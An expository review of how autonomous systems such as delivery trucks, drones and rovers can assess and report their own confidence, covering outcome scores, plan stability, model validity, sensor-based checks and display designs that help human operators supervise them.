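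In one test, the trusted solver looked 9 steps ahead on a network of 13 junctions. Solvers that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well, while those that looked 1 to 3 steps ahead did much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, only the solvers that looked 22 and 28 steps ahead matched it. So a solver that looked 10 steps ahead was good enough for the small network but poor on the large one, which is useful to know before sending a truck to a new city. The solver that looked the fewest steps ahead still scored 0.83 on the large network. Israelsen and colleagues think solvers that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead saw far enough to make the truck hesitate, and so lost points for the delay.

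The score depends heavily on the range of rewards that the engineers choose for comparison. In an artificial example, the same two reward distributions scored 0.667 with a range of 5 and 0.002 with a range of 0.05. The method also treats each set of rewards as a bell curve, which fits badly when the real totals form two clusters. I would be cautious about showing an operator this number on its own.

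 It makes more sense beside the outcome score, and Israelsen and colleagues reported the two together in an experiment with human supervisors.

### Plans that can survive trouble

Some planners don't use probabilities. A hierarchical planner, for example, breaks a large task into smaller ones, using stored rules about what each step requires. It might break delivering the doughnuts into loading the truck, crossing the bridge and unloading. *Computational Mechanisms to Support Reporting of Self Confidence of Automated/Autonomous Systems* (Kuter and Miller, 2015) proposed a way for such planners to report self-confidence.

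As Israelsen and colleagues describe it, the method assesses the stability of a plan. The software first searches for events that would make the plan fail, a step called counter-planning. It then tries to repair the plan to work around each one. The more threats the plan can adapt to, the more confident the system should be.

Suppose the search finds four threats to the morning delivery: a closed bridge, a gang on the ring road, a low battery and a locked gate at the customer's depot. If the software can find a way round all of them except the locked gate, the plan is fairly stable, and the dispatcher knows to ring the customer about the gate. She could not have learned that from a probability alone. But avoiding three of the four threats does not mean a 75% chance of success, because the gate may be locked one morning in a thousand or every Monday.

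"Stability" usually has another meaning in planning research. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that Fox and colleagues used the word in 2006 for the similarity between a repaired plan and the original. If a bridge is closed and the truck takes a completely different road, the plan is unstable in their sense, even though the successful detour counts in the plan's favour in Kuter and Miller's sense.

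The method's main weakness is that it can find only the threats that follow from its stored knowledge. Israelsen and colleagues object that it relies heavily on fixed knowledge bases and so suits only well-understood tasks and environments. It might suit a warehouse with fixed shelving, but probably not a city with a motorcycle gang.

### Outcomes an operator can name

An operator can't easily set a standard in points of reward. To ask for at least 500 points, the dispatcher would have to know how the designers scored delays and captures. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* therefore uses generalized outcome assessment, which replaces the reward with outcomes such as the battery charge left or the number of places visited. The software sorts the possible outcomes into classes and ranks them from worst to best. The operator picks the lowest acceptable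 class, z*, and the software calculates

excess = sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z) over every class z at or above z*

shortfall = sum of (z* − z) × P(z) over every class z below z*

where P(z) is the share of simulated runs in class z. The conversion to a score between −1 and +1 is the same as before. The extra 1 in the excess gives credit to runs that only just meet the standard.

Suppose an aircraft visits two targets in 50% of its simulated flights, three in 30% and four in 20%. If the operator wants at least three, the excess is 0.7, the shortfall is 0.5 and the score is 0.17. If she wants four, the excess is 0.2, the shortfall is 1.3 and the score is −0.73. The choice of classes also affects the score. With only two classes, "fewer than three" and "three or more", the first score would be 0, because the aircraft has a 50% chance of visiting at least three.

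The aircraft in the study used a learned world model instead of transition probabilities written by its designers. The researchers recorded 40,000 one-minute simulator flights with random control movements and trained a neural network on them to predict the aircraft's next state. The flight software used these predictions to choose actions and replanned every second.

The researchers then simulated a mission with six targets. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many as it could. They ran 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second, and turned the scores into verbal answers to an operator's questions.

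| Operator's question | Confidence in calm air | Confidence in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40% of the battery be left? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will it reach a target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Even chance |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

The question about three targets shows why it helps to use the whole distribution rather than only the average. The average number of visits fell only from 3 to 2.5 in the wind, but the aircraft visited anywhere from none to four targets, compared with almost always three in calm air. The wind occasionally helped, since only windy flights reached a fourth target.

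The verbal labels seem too strong. "Very good" covers every score above 0.5, and the researchers describe it as a high certainty of success. In calm air, the battery charge at the end of the flight averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 30% of those flights would finish with less than 40%, so "very good" would correspond to a chance of success of about 70%. An operator who heard "very good" would probably expect better odds. In the wind, the average was 27% with the same standard deviation. On the same assumption, "very bad" would correspond to a chance of success of about 30%.

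Twenty-five simulated flights are also too few to support near-certainty. Even if all 25 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. More flights would narrow this range but take longer to simulate. Analysing the results took less than a thousandth of a second, but simulating a set of flights took about 47 seconds on a laptop. That delay is acceptable before take-off, but during a 60-second mission a new estimate would arrive when the flight was nearly over, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air to wait for it.

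The study shows that the scores respond sensibly to wind. It gives no evidence that they match an aircraft's real success rate, because the researchers flew no real aircraft and did not check the scores against a separate set of flights. They say tests with live aircraft and human operators are still to come.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to top-down confidence is that it can be high even when the model is wrong. Suppose the truck's model assumes that the gang chases it, which gives a 5% chance of capture. But high fuel prices have since led the gang to wait in ambush (an example from Israelsen and colleagues), and the true chance is now 20%. The software simulates 10,000 deliveries and reports 95% confidence, with a sampling error of less than half a percentage point. Running more simulations would reduce the sampling error but not the error caused by the wrong assumption.

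Planning can make the error worse. A solver looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to favour roads where the model overestimates the reward. If the model wrongly shows one tunnel as safe, the solver will send the truck through it.

The model validity factor is meant to catch this. The software logs the states, actions and rewards from real deliveries and tests how well the model fits them. The surprise index is one possible test, and statisticians have others for models with explicit transition probabilities and fully visible states.

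Testing individual moves can reveal an error much sooner than counting failed deliveries. Two captures in ten deliveries would be weak evidence against the model, because a true capture rate of 5% would produce at least two about 9% of the time. But suppose the model gives the gang a 50% chance of turning towards the truck at each junction, and the real figure is 70%. Out of 100 independent turns, about 70 would be towards the truck, which is four standard deviations above the model's prediction of 50. The software could record that many turns in a few deliveries.

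This answers the objection well for a truck that repeats similar trips, but it has several gaps. The software has no log to test before the first delivery in a new city, which is when the dispatcher most needs to know whether the model is right. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the software could instead check whether the model has properties needed for safe planning, such as some minimum probability of escaping from certain states, but a model can pass that check and still describe the wrong city.

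A log also tests only the parts of the model that the truck has used. If the truck has always taken the bridge, a hundred good deliveries provide no evidence about the tunnel. When the bridge closes and the software plans a route through the tunnel, that record no longer supports the estimate.

Learned world models are even harder to test. Israelsen and colleagues say that measuring fit remains an open problem when the transition model is hidden inside a simulator or approximated by a neural network. The aircraft used such a model, so the factor is least developed for some of the systems that most need it.

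Even with a reliable validity score, it would still be unclear what to do with the 95%. Israelsen and colleagues suggest showing all five factors side by side or reporting the worst one. Reporting the worst one requires a common scale, which the framework doesn't yet have. A 0 for outcome assessment means that gains and losses balance, while a 0 for solver quality is the lowest possible score. They also describe work by Sweet and colleagues that treats confidence as a combination of the chance of success and how sensitive that chance is to uncertain data. The truck's software could apply this by repeating the simulations with several models that fit the log about equally well. If the results ranged from 75% to 95%, the dispatcher would have a reason to be careful that a single 95% would not show. But the range would include the effect of an ambush only if at least one of the models included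 the possibility that the gang would wait.

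## When the two kinds of confidence disagree

Bottom-up and top-down confidence differ when a truck has excellent sensors but no chance of arriving on time, or has a broken sensor but is almost certain to deliver. The dispatcher then has to decide which kind of confidence to act on.

### Four deliveries

Suppose a trip takes about an hour and the truck needs its rear camera only to reverse into loading docks. Some customers have a dock, while others unload at the kerb. The truck's software produces a bottom-up score from the condition of its sensors and a top-down estimate of its chance of delivering by noon.

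| Delivery | Bottom-up score | Top-down estimate | What the dispatcher should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sensors, easy goal (leaves at 9:00) | High | 99% | Leave the truck alone |
| Good sensors, unreachable goal (leaves at 11:30) | High | 0% | Agree a later time with the customer, or cancel |
| Failed rear camera, kerb delivery (leaves at 9:00) | Low | 99% | Let the truck go and book a repair for afterwards |
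| Failed rear camera, dock delivery (leaves at 9:00) | Low | 20% if the simulation includes the fault, 99% if it doesn't | Send another truck, or ask the customer to have someone guide it in |

The truck that leaves at 11:30 drives well, but its trip is too long, and no sensor reading will show that problem. The dispatcher would therefore gain nothing by driving it remotely.

The two deliveries with a failed camera are harder to tell apart. If the simulation assumes a working camera, the dispatcher sees a low bottom-up score and a 99% chance of success for both, although only the kerb delivery is likely to succeed. The software can distinguish them by removing the camera from the simulated truck and running the trips again. The estimate stays at 99% for the kerb delivery and falls to 20% for the dock delivery. This works only if the simulation includes the reversing manoeuvre. If it ends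 at the customer's gate, both estimates stay at 99%.

To compare how useful each approach is to the dispatcher, suppose there are 100 deliveries. In 80 of them the sensors are good, and the goal is easy in 70 and unreachable in 10. In the other 20 the camera has failed, and 15 of those are kerb deliveries and 5 are dock deliveries. Of the 100 deliveries, 15 need her attention.

| The dispatcher checks every delivery with | Checks | Problems found, out of 15 |
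|---|---|---|
| A low bottom-up score | 20 | 5 |
| A low top-down estimate, if the simulation includes the camera fault | 15 | 15 |
| A low top-down estimate, if it doesn't | 10 | 10 |
| Either one low | 30 | 15 |

Top-down confidence does better here even when the simulation omits the fault, but this result depends on the mix of problems. The bottom-up score would do better for a fleet with old cameras, generous deadlines and many docks. Checking every delivery that has either kind of warning finds all the problems, but half of the checks are unnecessary.

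### The argument for goal-based reports

The case for giving operators top-down confidence has three premises:

1. Operators decide about tasks.
2. A report to an operator should bear on her decision.
3. The condition of the sensors does not settle that decision on its own.

If all three hold, the report should be about the task.

Israelsen and colleagues support the claim that operators decide about tasks. In their doughnut example, the supervisor has no detailed knowledge of the truck and can only approve the run or cancel it before it starts. They also argue that people who supervise others don't usually examine the assumptions behind a task before delegating it, but think about what the other person or machine is likely to do, given its apparent abilities and goals. This is true of a dispatcher but less true of a workshop manager, who decides which trucks to repair and has good reason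 to want the sensor scores.

A report should bear on the dispatcher's decision. If she would do the same thing whatever the report contained, it has taken up her time without helping her decide. Israelsen and colleagues apply this idea to transparency. For a system that carries out delegated tasks, they are more concerned with showing whether it can do the task as the user intends than with showing how it works. A report can also be useful after the decision, since knowing why a truck failed may help the dispatcher judge the next delivery.

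The premise about sensors needs careful wording, because a sensor's condition is still evidence of whether a truck needs attention. In the example of 100 deliveries, 5 of the 20 trucks with a failed camera need attention (25%), compared with 10 of the 80 trucks with good sensors (12.5%). Trucks with a failed camera are twice as likely to have a problem, but three out of four of them don't have one. The dispatcher can better judge which trucks need attention if she knows which customers have docks, but then she is working out the top-down answer herself, which takes time.

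One alternative is to check directly whether the conditions that the truck's designers assumed still hold. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* takes this approach. The truck's software might check that the road is dry, the map is current and the rear camera works. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system depends on a huge number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computation than the original decision. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. And a false assumption may change the odds without deciding the outcome, since the truck could still get through if the gang's motorcycles broke down. These are good reasons not to give a dispatcher the whole list, but the software could still check a few assumptions that designers know to be important.

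### The argument for data-based reports

The argument for showing bottom-up evidence as well starts from how the software calculates the top-down estimate:

1. The software calculates the chance of success inside a model of the task.
2. No model includes everything that can affect the task.
3. Checks on sensors and data can reveal some of what the model leaves out.

An operator who sees only the top-down estimate will therefore miss some useful warnings.

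The first premise is true by definition for a simulated estimate. On the second premise, Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on a system's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not. The designers of the doughnut truck may have modelled the gang's usual behaviour but not the effect of unusual weather on the roadside sensors that track the gang. The operator can also add a requirement after the design is finished, such as saving fuel or avoiding potholes.

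Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for assessing outcomes and planning assume that perception is accurate, which is an important omission. If faulty roadside sensors place the gang in the wrong part of town, the software may plan a route that avoids an empty street and report high confidence in that route. Comparing the sensors' readings with each other, or with the model's predictions, might reveal the fault.

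Israelsen and colleagues also point out that the outcome score is trustworthy only if the planning is good, and that both depend on the model, but that a poor outcome score is no reason to doubt the planner or the model. A low sensor score is a reason for the dispatcher to question the 99%, which can justify ignoring the sensor score only if the simulation has already taken the fault into account.

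Bottom-up checks also miss some problems. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. If a bridge closed an hour ago, the truck's sensors may work perfectly and its readings may match the model until the bridge comes into view. Records of past missions can reveal some of the problems these checks miss. Israelsen and Ahmed describe past performance as a way to make up for oversights in the theory. For example, the log may show that deliveries to one customer often fail on Mondays, even if nothing in the sensor data or the simulation explains why.

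The two arguments are compatible, because one is about what the operator needs to know and the other is about what the software might miss. If the software can work out how a failed camera changes the chance of delivery, the dispatcher needs only the new estimate. Otherwise, she also needs a warning that the estimate may be wrong.

### How the operator takes in the information

The terms "data-driven" and "goal-driven" have another meaning in research on situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In Mica Endsley's theory, the terms describe attention. Attention is data-driven when something noticeable, such as a flashing light, draws it, and goal-driven when a person looks for information she needs for her current goal. People switch between the two.

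This has nothing to do with how a machine calculates its confidence, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Something draws the dispatcher's attention | The dispatcher looks for the information |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up confidence | A light flashes because a rear camera has failed | Before sending a truck to a loading dock, she checks its rear camera |
| Top-down confidence | A truck's icon turns red because its chance of arriving by noon has fallen | She opens a truck's page to see whether it will arrive by noon |

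Confusing the two meanings of confidence can lead designers to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a dispatcher doesn't notice a truck's estimate fall to 20% because she is busy with another truck. A more noticeable display might help her, but a better simulation would not. If she instead sees an estimate of 99% that should be 20%, a more noticeable display would only make the error more convincing.

### The chance of success and its sensitivity to data

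*Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller, 2016) was an early attempt to bring the goal and the data together. According to Israelsen and colleagues, it turned the hand-set scores of Hutchins and colleagues into a process that planning software could carry out itself.

Sweet and colleagues distinguish the chance of success from its sensitivity to uncertain data. Both quantities concern the task, so this distinction doesn't quite match the one between bottom-up and top-down confidence. The sensitivity measures how much an error in the data would affect the result. For the kerb delivery, the chance of success is 99% with or without the rear camera, so it isn't sensitive to the camera at all. For the dock delivery, it falls from 99% with the camera to 20% without it.

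The sensitivity can change what the operator should do even when the probability is the same. Suppose the software can't tell whether the rear camera has failed and gives each possibility a 50% chance, so its overall estimate for the dock delivery is about 60%. Another truck may also have a 60% chance of success, but because of traffic that nobody can predict. The dispatcher should ask someone to look at the camera, since the estimate will rise to 99% if it works and fall to 20% if it has failed, but there is nothing useful to check for the truck facing traffic.

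Israelsen and colleagues consider this approach more abstract than their own framework because it sets no competency standards and defines no formal scores for the uncertain parts of the system's reasoning. It also covers only the uncertainties that someone included in the calculation.

### A summary that opens onto its causes

A system can combine the two approaches in its calculations. *Self-Aware Vehicles* (Gregory, Leonard and Scotti, 2016) describes a vehicle that monitors its own condition, assesses what it can do now and later, and judges whether it can meet its mission objectives. It then either adjusts its behaviour to complete the mission or changes the mission to suit its abilities. If a truck has worn brakes, its software might calculate that the truck needs a longer stopping distance, so it must drive more slowly and will arrive at 12:20. The dispatcher can ask the customer to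 wait 20 minutes without knowing anything about brakes. But engineers have to describe the effect of each fault in advance, so this works better for worn brakes than for a fault that nobody has seen before.

The dispatcher may still want to know why the estimate is low. The software could identify the cause by repeating the simulations with one thing changed at a time. For the truck that leaves at 11:30, new sensors would leave the chance of success at 0%, while a deadline of 1:00 would raise it to nearly 100%. For the dock delivery, a later deadline would make no difference, but a working camera would raise the chance from 20% to 99%. The display could then show the cause next to the estimate.

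Each of these tests needs its own set of simulations, so testing five possible causes takes about five times as long as a single estimate. That may be acceptable before departure but too slow in traffic. Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that act together. If the truck has a failed camera and an impossible deadline, fixing either one alone leaves the delivery almost certain to fail.

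McGinley and Ahmed's *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* proposes an interface that lets the operator look into the causes herself. In their example, the operator has to decide whether to send a rover across the moon to collect and analyse rock samples. The rover may hit a boulder, get stuck in a crater or run out of fuel.

The prototype builds on two scores from the framework of Israelsen and colleagues, outcome assessment and solver quality. The operator can examine the details behind both scores before deciding. The screen shows the distribution of total rewards from the rover's predicted runs, with several possible standards marked on it, so she can see how the reported confidence changes as she moves from a lenient standard to a strict one. She can also match points on the distribution to expected outcomes on a map of the terrain.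 If the worst results all come from runs that pass close to one crater, she can see why the rover's confidence is low.

This brings back some of the detail that a confidence score was supposed to replace. Israelsen and Ahmed contrast an operator who sees a confidence score with one who has to look at policies, models and complex probability distributions. The extra detail seems reasonable for someone planning one rover trip with time to spare, but a dispatcher with six trucks in motion would probably use only the summary.

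McGinley and Ahmed planned to test the prototype with a points system. The operator would gain 1 point for sending the rover on a successful trip, lose 1 for a failed trip and lose 0.25 for declining to send it. Under these rules, she should send the rover whenever its chance of success is above 37.5%. If the software reports 90% or 5%, and the report is accurate, the decision is easy and the extra detail adds little. The detail is more likely to help when the chance is close to 37.5%, or when the operator suspects the report is wrong.

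However, the screen shows only causes that the rover's model includes. The operator can discover that the route passes a dangerous crater, but not that a wheel sensor has drifted, unless the model accounts for sensor drift. To cover that case, the interface would also need to show evidence about the sensors and the model.

McGinley and Ahmed expected the added detail to improve operators' scores and increase their reported trust. They suggested, for example, that an operator may lose less faith in a rover after a failure if it had reported low confidence and she could see the obstacles that caused it. Higher trust would be good only if the rover's performance justified it, so scores would be a better test than reported trust. They also planned to record which parts of the screen operators used.

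They presented the prototype and the study as a proposal and reported no results. Four years later, Israelsen and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people used confidence reports to supervise simulated delivery trucks and robots on navigation and search tasks. They did not mention a test of the rover interface, so it may never have gone beyond a prototype.

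## Displays that show confidence at a glance

A dispatcher may not use the confidence estimates for her trucks, even if they are accurate. If they arrive as numbers in a table, she has to read each one, recall what is normal for that truck and judge whether the difference matters, perhaps while talking to a customer. Designers of perception-based displays try to let her see or feel that one truck differs from the others before she has to think about why.

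### Skills, rules and reasoning

Some displays need less thought than others, which Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of complex plants, explained by distinguishing three kinds of behaviour. In skill-based behaviour, people respond directly to what they perceive, as drivers do when they keep a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, they recognise a situation and apply a learned rule, such as stopping at a red light. In knowledge-based behaviour, they have no rule that fits, so they reason from what they know about the system. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe the matching kinds of information as signals, signs and symbols. People interpret a signal directly, read a sign by convention and have to work out what a symbol means.

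The same reading can be a symbol to one operator and a sign to another. A new dispatcher who reads "position error 6 m" has to work out what a six-metre error would mean for a truck on that street. An experienced colleague may know that anything above five metres calls for a check. Most displays that people call intuitive also depend on a learned rule. A red icon, for example, means trouble only by convention. A vibration on the left side of the body that warns of a car on the left is closer to a signal.

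Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed these ideas into a design method they called ecological interface design. The designer works out the constraints on the task, such as how far a truck can travel on its battery, and then draws them so that the operator can see how close the system is to its limits. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a display for drone swarms that does this. The map shades the ground a drone will cover along its planned path, and the shading stops where the battery would run out. An operator who saw only "battery 41%" would have to work out that point from the drone's speed, its power use and the length of the path.

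*Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to naval reconnaissance with unmanned vehicles. On the map, a blue boundary shows where an enemy could detect the vehicles, and a red one shows where the vehicles could be lost. The red boundary combines enemy weapons, bad weather and each vehicle's range, so the operator does not have to compare them herself.

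Some evidence for ecological displays comes from a study by Jamieson, cited by Cha and colleagues, in which operators of a simulated petrochemical process performed better and diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with the existing one. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a new display often contains information that the old one lacked. The operators may have gained from the extra information, from the way the display showed it, or from both.

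### Twelve numbers or four shapes

Reasoning from values is slow and takes attention that the operator needs for other tasks. Perception is fast, and for some features it can cover several objects at once. A display should therefore map confidence to something the operator can perceive directly. The argument's most doubtful assumption is that this mapping preserves the information she needs for her decision.

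An experiment by Gunn and colleagues, described in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), supports the claims about speed and attention. It compared two ways of showing warnings to people controlling a drone. One display changed the appearance of an item, while the other required people to manipulate symbols to tell whether there was a threat. With the first display, people detected more threats, raised fewer false alarms, responded faster and reported a lower workload.

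Suppose the dispatcher has four trucks, and each sends her three readings:

| Truck | Time to spare before the deadline | Battery left on arrival | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 min | 31% | 1.9 m |
| B | 19 min | 33% | 2.1 m |
| C | 21 min | 28% | 6.0 m |
| D | 20 min | 30% | 2.0 m |

The normal values are 20 minutes, 30% and 2 metres. The dispatcher has to compare 12 numbers with these and remember that a high number is good in the first two columns but bad in the third. At one second per comparison, each round takes her 12 seconds. She then has to judge each truck from its three comparisons.

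The software could draw each truck as a triangle instead. It divides each reading by its normal value and inverts the ratio for position error, so that a larger result is always better. Each result sets the distance of one corner from the centre. Trucks A, B and D become nearly regular triangles of about the same size. Truck C's distances are 1.05, 0.93 and 0.33, so the dispatcher sees one distorted triangle among the four.

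Designers call this a configural display because several values form one figure. The regularity of the triangle is an emergent feature, a property of the whole figure that none of the three readings has on its own. Chen and colleagues' 2010 review reports an experiment in which Furukawa and Parasuraman tested a display with an emergent feature. Operators detected significantly more of an automated system's errors with it than with separate readings, and eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the display. This is good evidence for the argument, because operators who find more errors only by looking longer have less attention left for other work.

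The triangles don't make every problem obvious. If a truck has 10 minutes to spare, 15% of its battery left and a position error of 4 metres, all three distances halve. Its triangle is still regular, and the only warning is that its area is a quarter of the normal size. If fog increases the position error of all four trucks, all four triangles are distorted and none stands out. A faint outline of the normal triangle behind each one would help with both problems.

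Truck C may also be in no danger, since a 6-metre position error might not matter on a motorway. If the software can calculate each truck's chance of arriving on time, four bars would answer the dispatcher's question more directly than four triangles. A configural display is more useful when the software has good readings but can't work out how they combine.

### Features that stand out

Some features, called pre-attentive cues, stand out before a person directs attention to them. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) gives number, length, closure, hue, size and curvature as examples. People can find one red icon among twenty green ones almost as quickly as among four. They are usually much slower to find an icon that differs only in its combination of features, such as a small red one among large red ones and small green ones. If a display uses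 colour for battery charge and size for punctuality, operators can therefore easily spot a low battery or a late truck, but will find it harder to spot a truck with both problems.

A bar shows confidence by its length, so operators can easily compare several trucks if the bars start from the same line. Bars work less well near the top of the scale. On a bar 10 centimetres long, 95% and 99% differ by only 4 millimetres, although a truck with 95% confidence should fail five times as often. Bars that show the risk of failure would be 5 millimetres and 1 millimetre long, which is much easier to notice. However, Chen and colleagues' 2014 report recommends showing military outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take greater risks when they think about a choice in terms of losses. Bars that show risk still seem better for a dispatcher who only needs to find the truck in trouble.

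A trend line shows how confidence has changed recently, as in a display that experimenters gave to pilots flying in icing conditions. Two trucks may both have 60% confidence, but one has fallen from 90% in ten minutes while the other has risen from 40%. The dispatcher can see from the slopes that something has gone wrong for the first truck. She shouldn't assume that its confidence will fall to 30% in another ten minutes, because a good estimate would already account for any fall the software could foresee. Extending the line makes more sense for a physical quantity such as battery charge, which can fall at a steady rate.

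Blur and transparency can show uncertainty without a scale. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment in which Finger and Bisantz asked people to identify icons as hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). Some people saw icons that became less distinct as the identification became less certain, some saw clear icons with probabilities, and some saw both cues. Those who had only the degraded icons did better than those who also had probabilities, perhaps because the numbers gave people more to read but little more that they could use.

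Fading an icon makes it easier to overlook, which helps only if the operator should ignore it. In an example from Kilgore and Voshell (2014), which Chen and colleagues reproduce, a display for people who supervise teams of unmanned vehicles makes a vehicle's icon larger if it can reach the target sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the task. When the software recommends a distant vehicle over a nearby one, the operator can see from the faded icon that the nearby one is less suitable. If a dispatcher's software faded trucks with uncertain estimates, she would be less likely to notice the ones she should check.

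### Judgements that did not follow the display

Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a strip of 30 lights in a driving simulator. All the lights showed the same colour at once, ranging from red for low reliability to green for high. The 20 participants checked sums and memorised letters on a tablet, and the researchers mounted the strip above it so that participants could see the lights without looking away from their main task.

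The simulated car travelled at 108 km/h and overtook slower vehicles by itself. Sometimes it failed to detect oncoming traffic and pulled out, and sometimes it waited seven seconds for an oncoming car that didn't exist. Participants could correct it with the brake or accelerator. In the main test periods, the car handled 70% of encounters correctly, whether the strip stayed between 10% and 50% or between 50% and 90%. In shorter periods between them, the colours did correspond to whether the next manoeuvre would succeed.

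All the participants wanted a car to communicate its reliability, and 70% expected this in risky situations. Ninety per cent noticed no difference in the car's performance between the blocks of the experiment. Yet participants said they trusted the car more when the strip was reddish, the opposite of what the colours were meant to convey. Perhaps the car did better than a reddish strip had led them to expect. Their approval of the idea is weak evidence that the strip would help them intervene at the right moments, especially as its values did not track the car's accuracy in the main periods.

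A study at NASA looked at whether more information about possible outcomes changes people's confidence in a drone. Trujillo, in *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival*, simulated a drone that had to reach a gate within set limits of latitude, longitude, altitude and time. She used five displays, each adding something to the one before:

1. The drone's current position and planned path.
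2. A dot for each predicted deviation at the gate, on a scale with a green area inside the limits and red areas outside.
3. Bars for the range of possible deviations.
4. The numerical values.
5. The likelihood of each value.

Nine participants each completed three 30-second runs with each display. The simulation paused three times during each run so they could rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the drone would reach its gate. Trujillo used regression to find which factors predicted the final ratings. The participant's earlier ratings, the type of participant, the size of the drone's deviations and when in the session the run occurred were significant factors, but the choice of display was not.

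Participants with low frustration and good performance gave final ratings 15 points higher than those with high frustration and poor performance, other things equal. Large deviations lowered the ratings by only 9 points. This is discouraging for appropriate trust, because the ratings varied more with differences between people than with the size of the drones' deviations. Trujillo suggests that the displays may still have mattered because they made the deviations easier to see. If so, large deviations should have lowered ratings more with the fuller displays than with the path alone, but her equation has no term for this. She calls the results preliminary, and a study of nine people making short runs could easily fail to detect a useful difference.

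### Uncertainty through touch

Drivers can't watch a display and the road at the same time, but they can feel a vibration without moving their eyes. In *Feeling Uncertain*, Driessen (2019) tested a belt with 16 small motors around the driver's waist. When the software could determine which lane another vehicle was in, a motor vibrated in that vehicle's direction. The vibration began when a collision was less than nine seconds away at the current speeds, and grew stronger as that time shortened.

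When the software detected a vehicle ahead or behind but could not identify its lane, the belt's vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions once a second. When the software identified the lane, the vibration stayed at a single point. The belt conveyed uncertainty about where another vehicle was, not the chance that a driving task would succeed.

Driessen varied the software's certainty and the driver's certainty separately. Fog limited the driver's view to about 33 metres. In rain or a tunnel, the software could not tell which lane a vehicle was in when it was more than 33 metres away. Drivers aimed for 120 km/h, while other vehicles approached from behind at 160 km/h or appeared ahead at 80 km/h. The gap closed at about 11 metres per second in both cases, so the nine-second warning began at about 100 metres. In fog, drivers could see a vehicle only three seconds before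 a possible collision, so the belt warned them about six seconds earlier.

Drivers performed better when the belt gave uncertain information than when it gave none until the software was confident enough. In poor visibility, they also found the uncertain signal about as acceptable as the precise one. But a belt that waited until a vehicle was within 33 metres would warn a driver in fog no earlier than her own eyes would. The result is good evidence that a vague early warning can be better than no warning, but weaker evidence that drivers needed the moving pattern, because a steady vibration meaning "something ahead" might also have helped them.

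### Status, reasoning and projection

The US Army's work on robot displays starts with what information to show. Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014, building on Endsley's theory of situation awareness. An "agent" in their model is an autonomous vehicle, robot or piece of software. The model has three levels:

| Level | What the operator learns | Example for a delivery truck |
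|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | It is taking the ring road |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The bridge is closed |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, including its chance of success and its uncertainty | It will probably arrive at 11:40, but traffic could make it late |

Machine self-confidence belongs to the third level of Chen and colleagues' model. In Endsley's theory, perception, understanding and projection build on each other, but Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels of their model. Someone with little time might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. For example, a dispatcher could approve the ring road because it led to an 11:40 arrival, without knowing about the bridge.

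The model specifies what information to show, but designers still have to decide how to show it. In *Displaying Information To Support Transparency For Autonomous Platforms*, Selkowitz, Larios and colleagues (2017) report using ecological interface design, integrated displays and pre-attentive cues for an Army robot that accompanies soldiers on foot.

Boyce and colleagues tested three versions of an early display for that robot with 45 students, 15 for each version. The basic version used coloured icons to show the current state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second added reasoning, shown as red and green zones on the map for shelling, radio reception and terrain. The third also showed the expected state of the robot's resources at the end of the route, and faded some zones to mark them as uncertain. The students watched six scenarios and answered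 questions about the robot, but did not control it.

| | Status | Status and reasoning | Status, reasoning, projection and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before, out of 77 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after, out of 77 | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Correct answers on why the robot lost resources | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

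Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasoning. The pattern of changes across the three groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), comparisons between individual groups were not significant, and a second trust questionnaire did not show this pattern. The large gap in answers about lost resources arose mainly because the first group's display had no hazard zones. On questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. Differences in workload and usability were not significant, but with 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed real differences.

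The third group largely ignored the features unique to its display. When the researchers asked which parts had been useful, 12 people named the current status icons, and nobody named the predicted status or the uncertainty. Prediction and uncertainty may have been of little use to people who had no decisions to make.

Boyce and colleagues expected more transparency to raise trust. Chen and colleagues' 2014 model does not predict this, and they say trust should fall if the extra information shows that an agent is unreliable. To test whether trust is appropriate, researchers would need to vary how well the robot performs and see whether trust changes with it.

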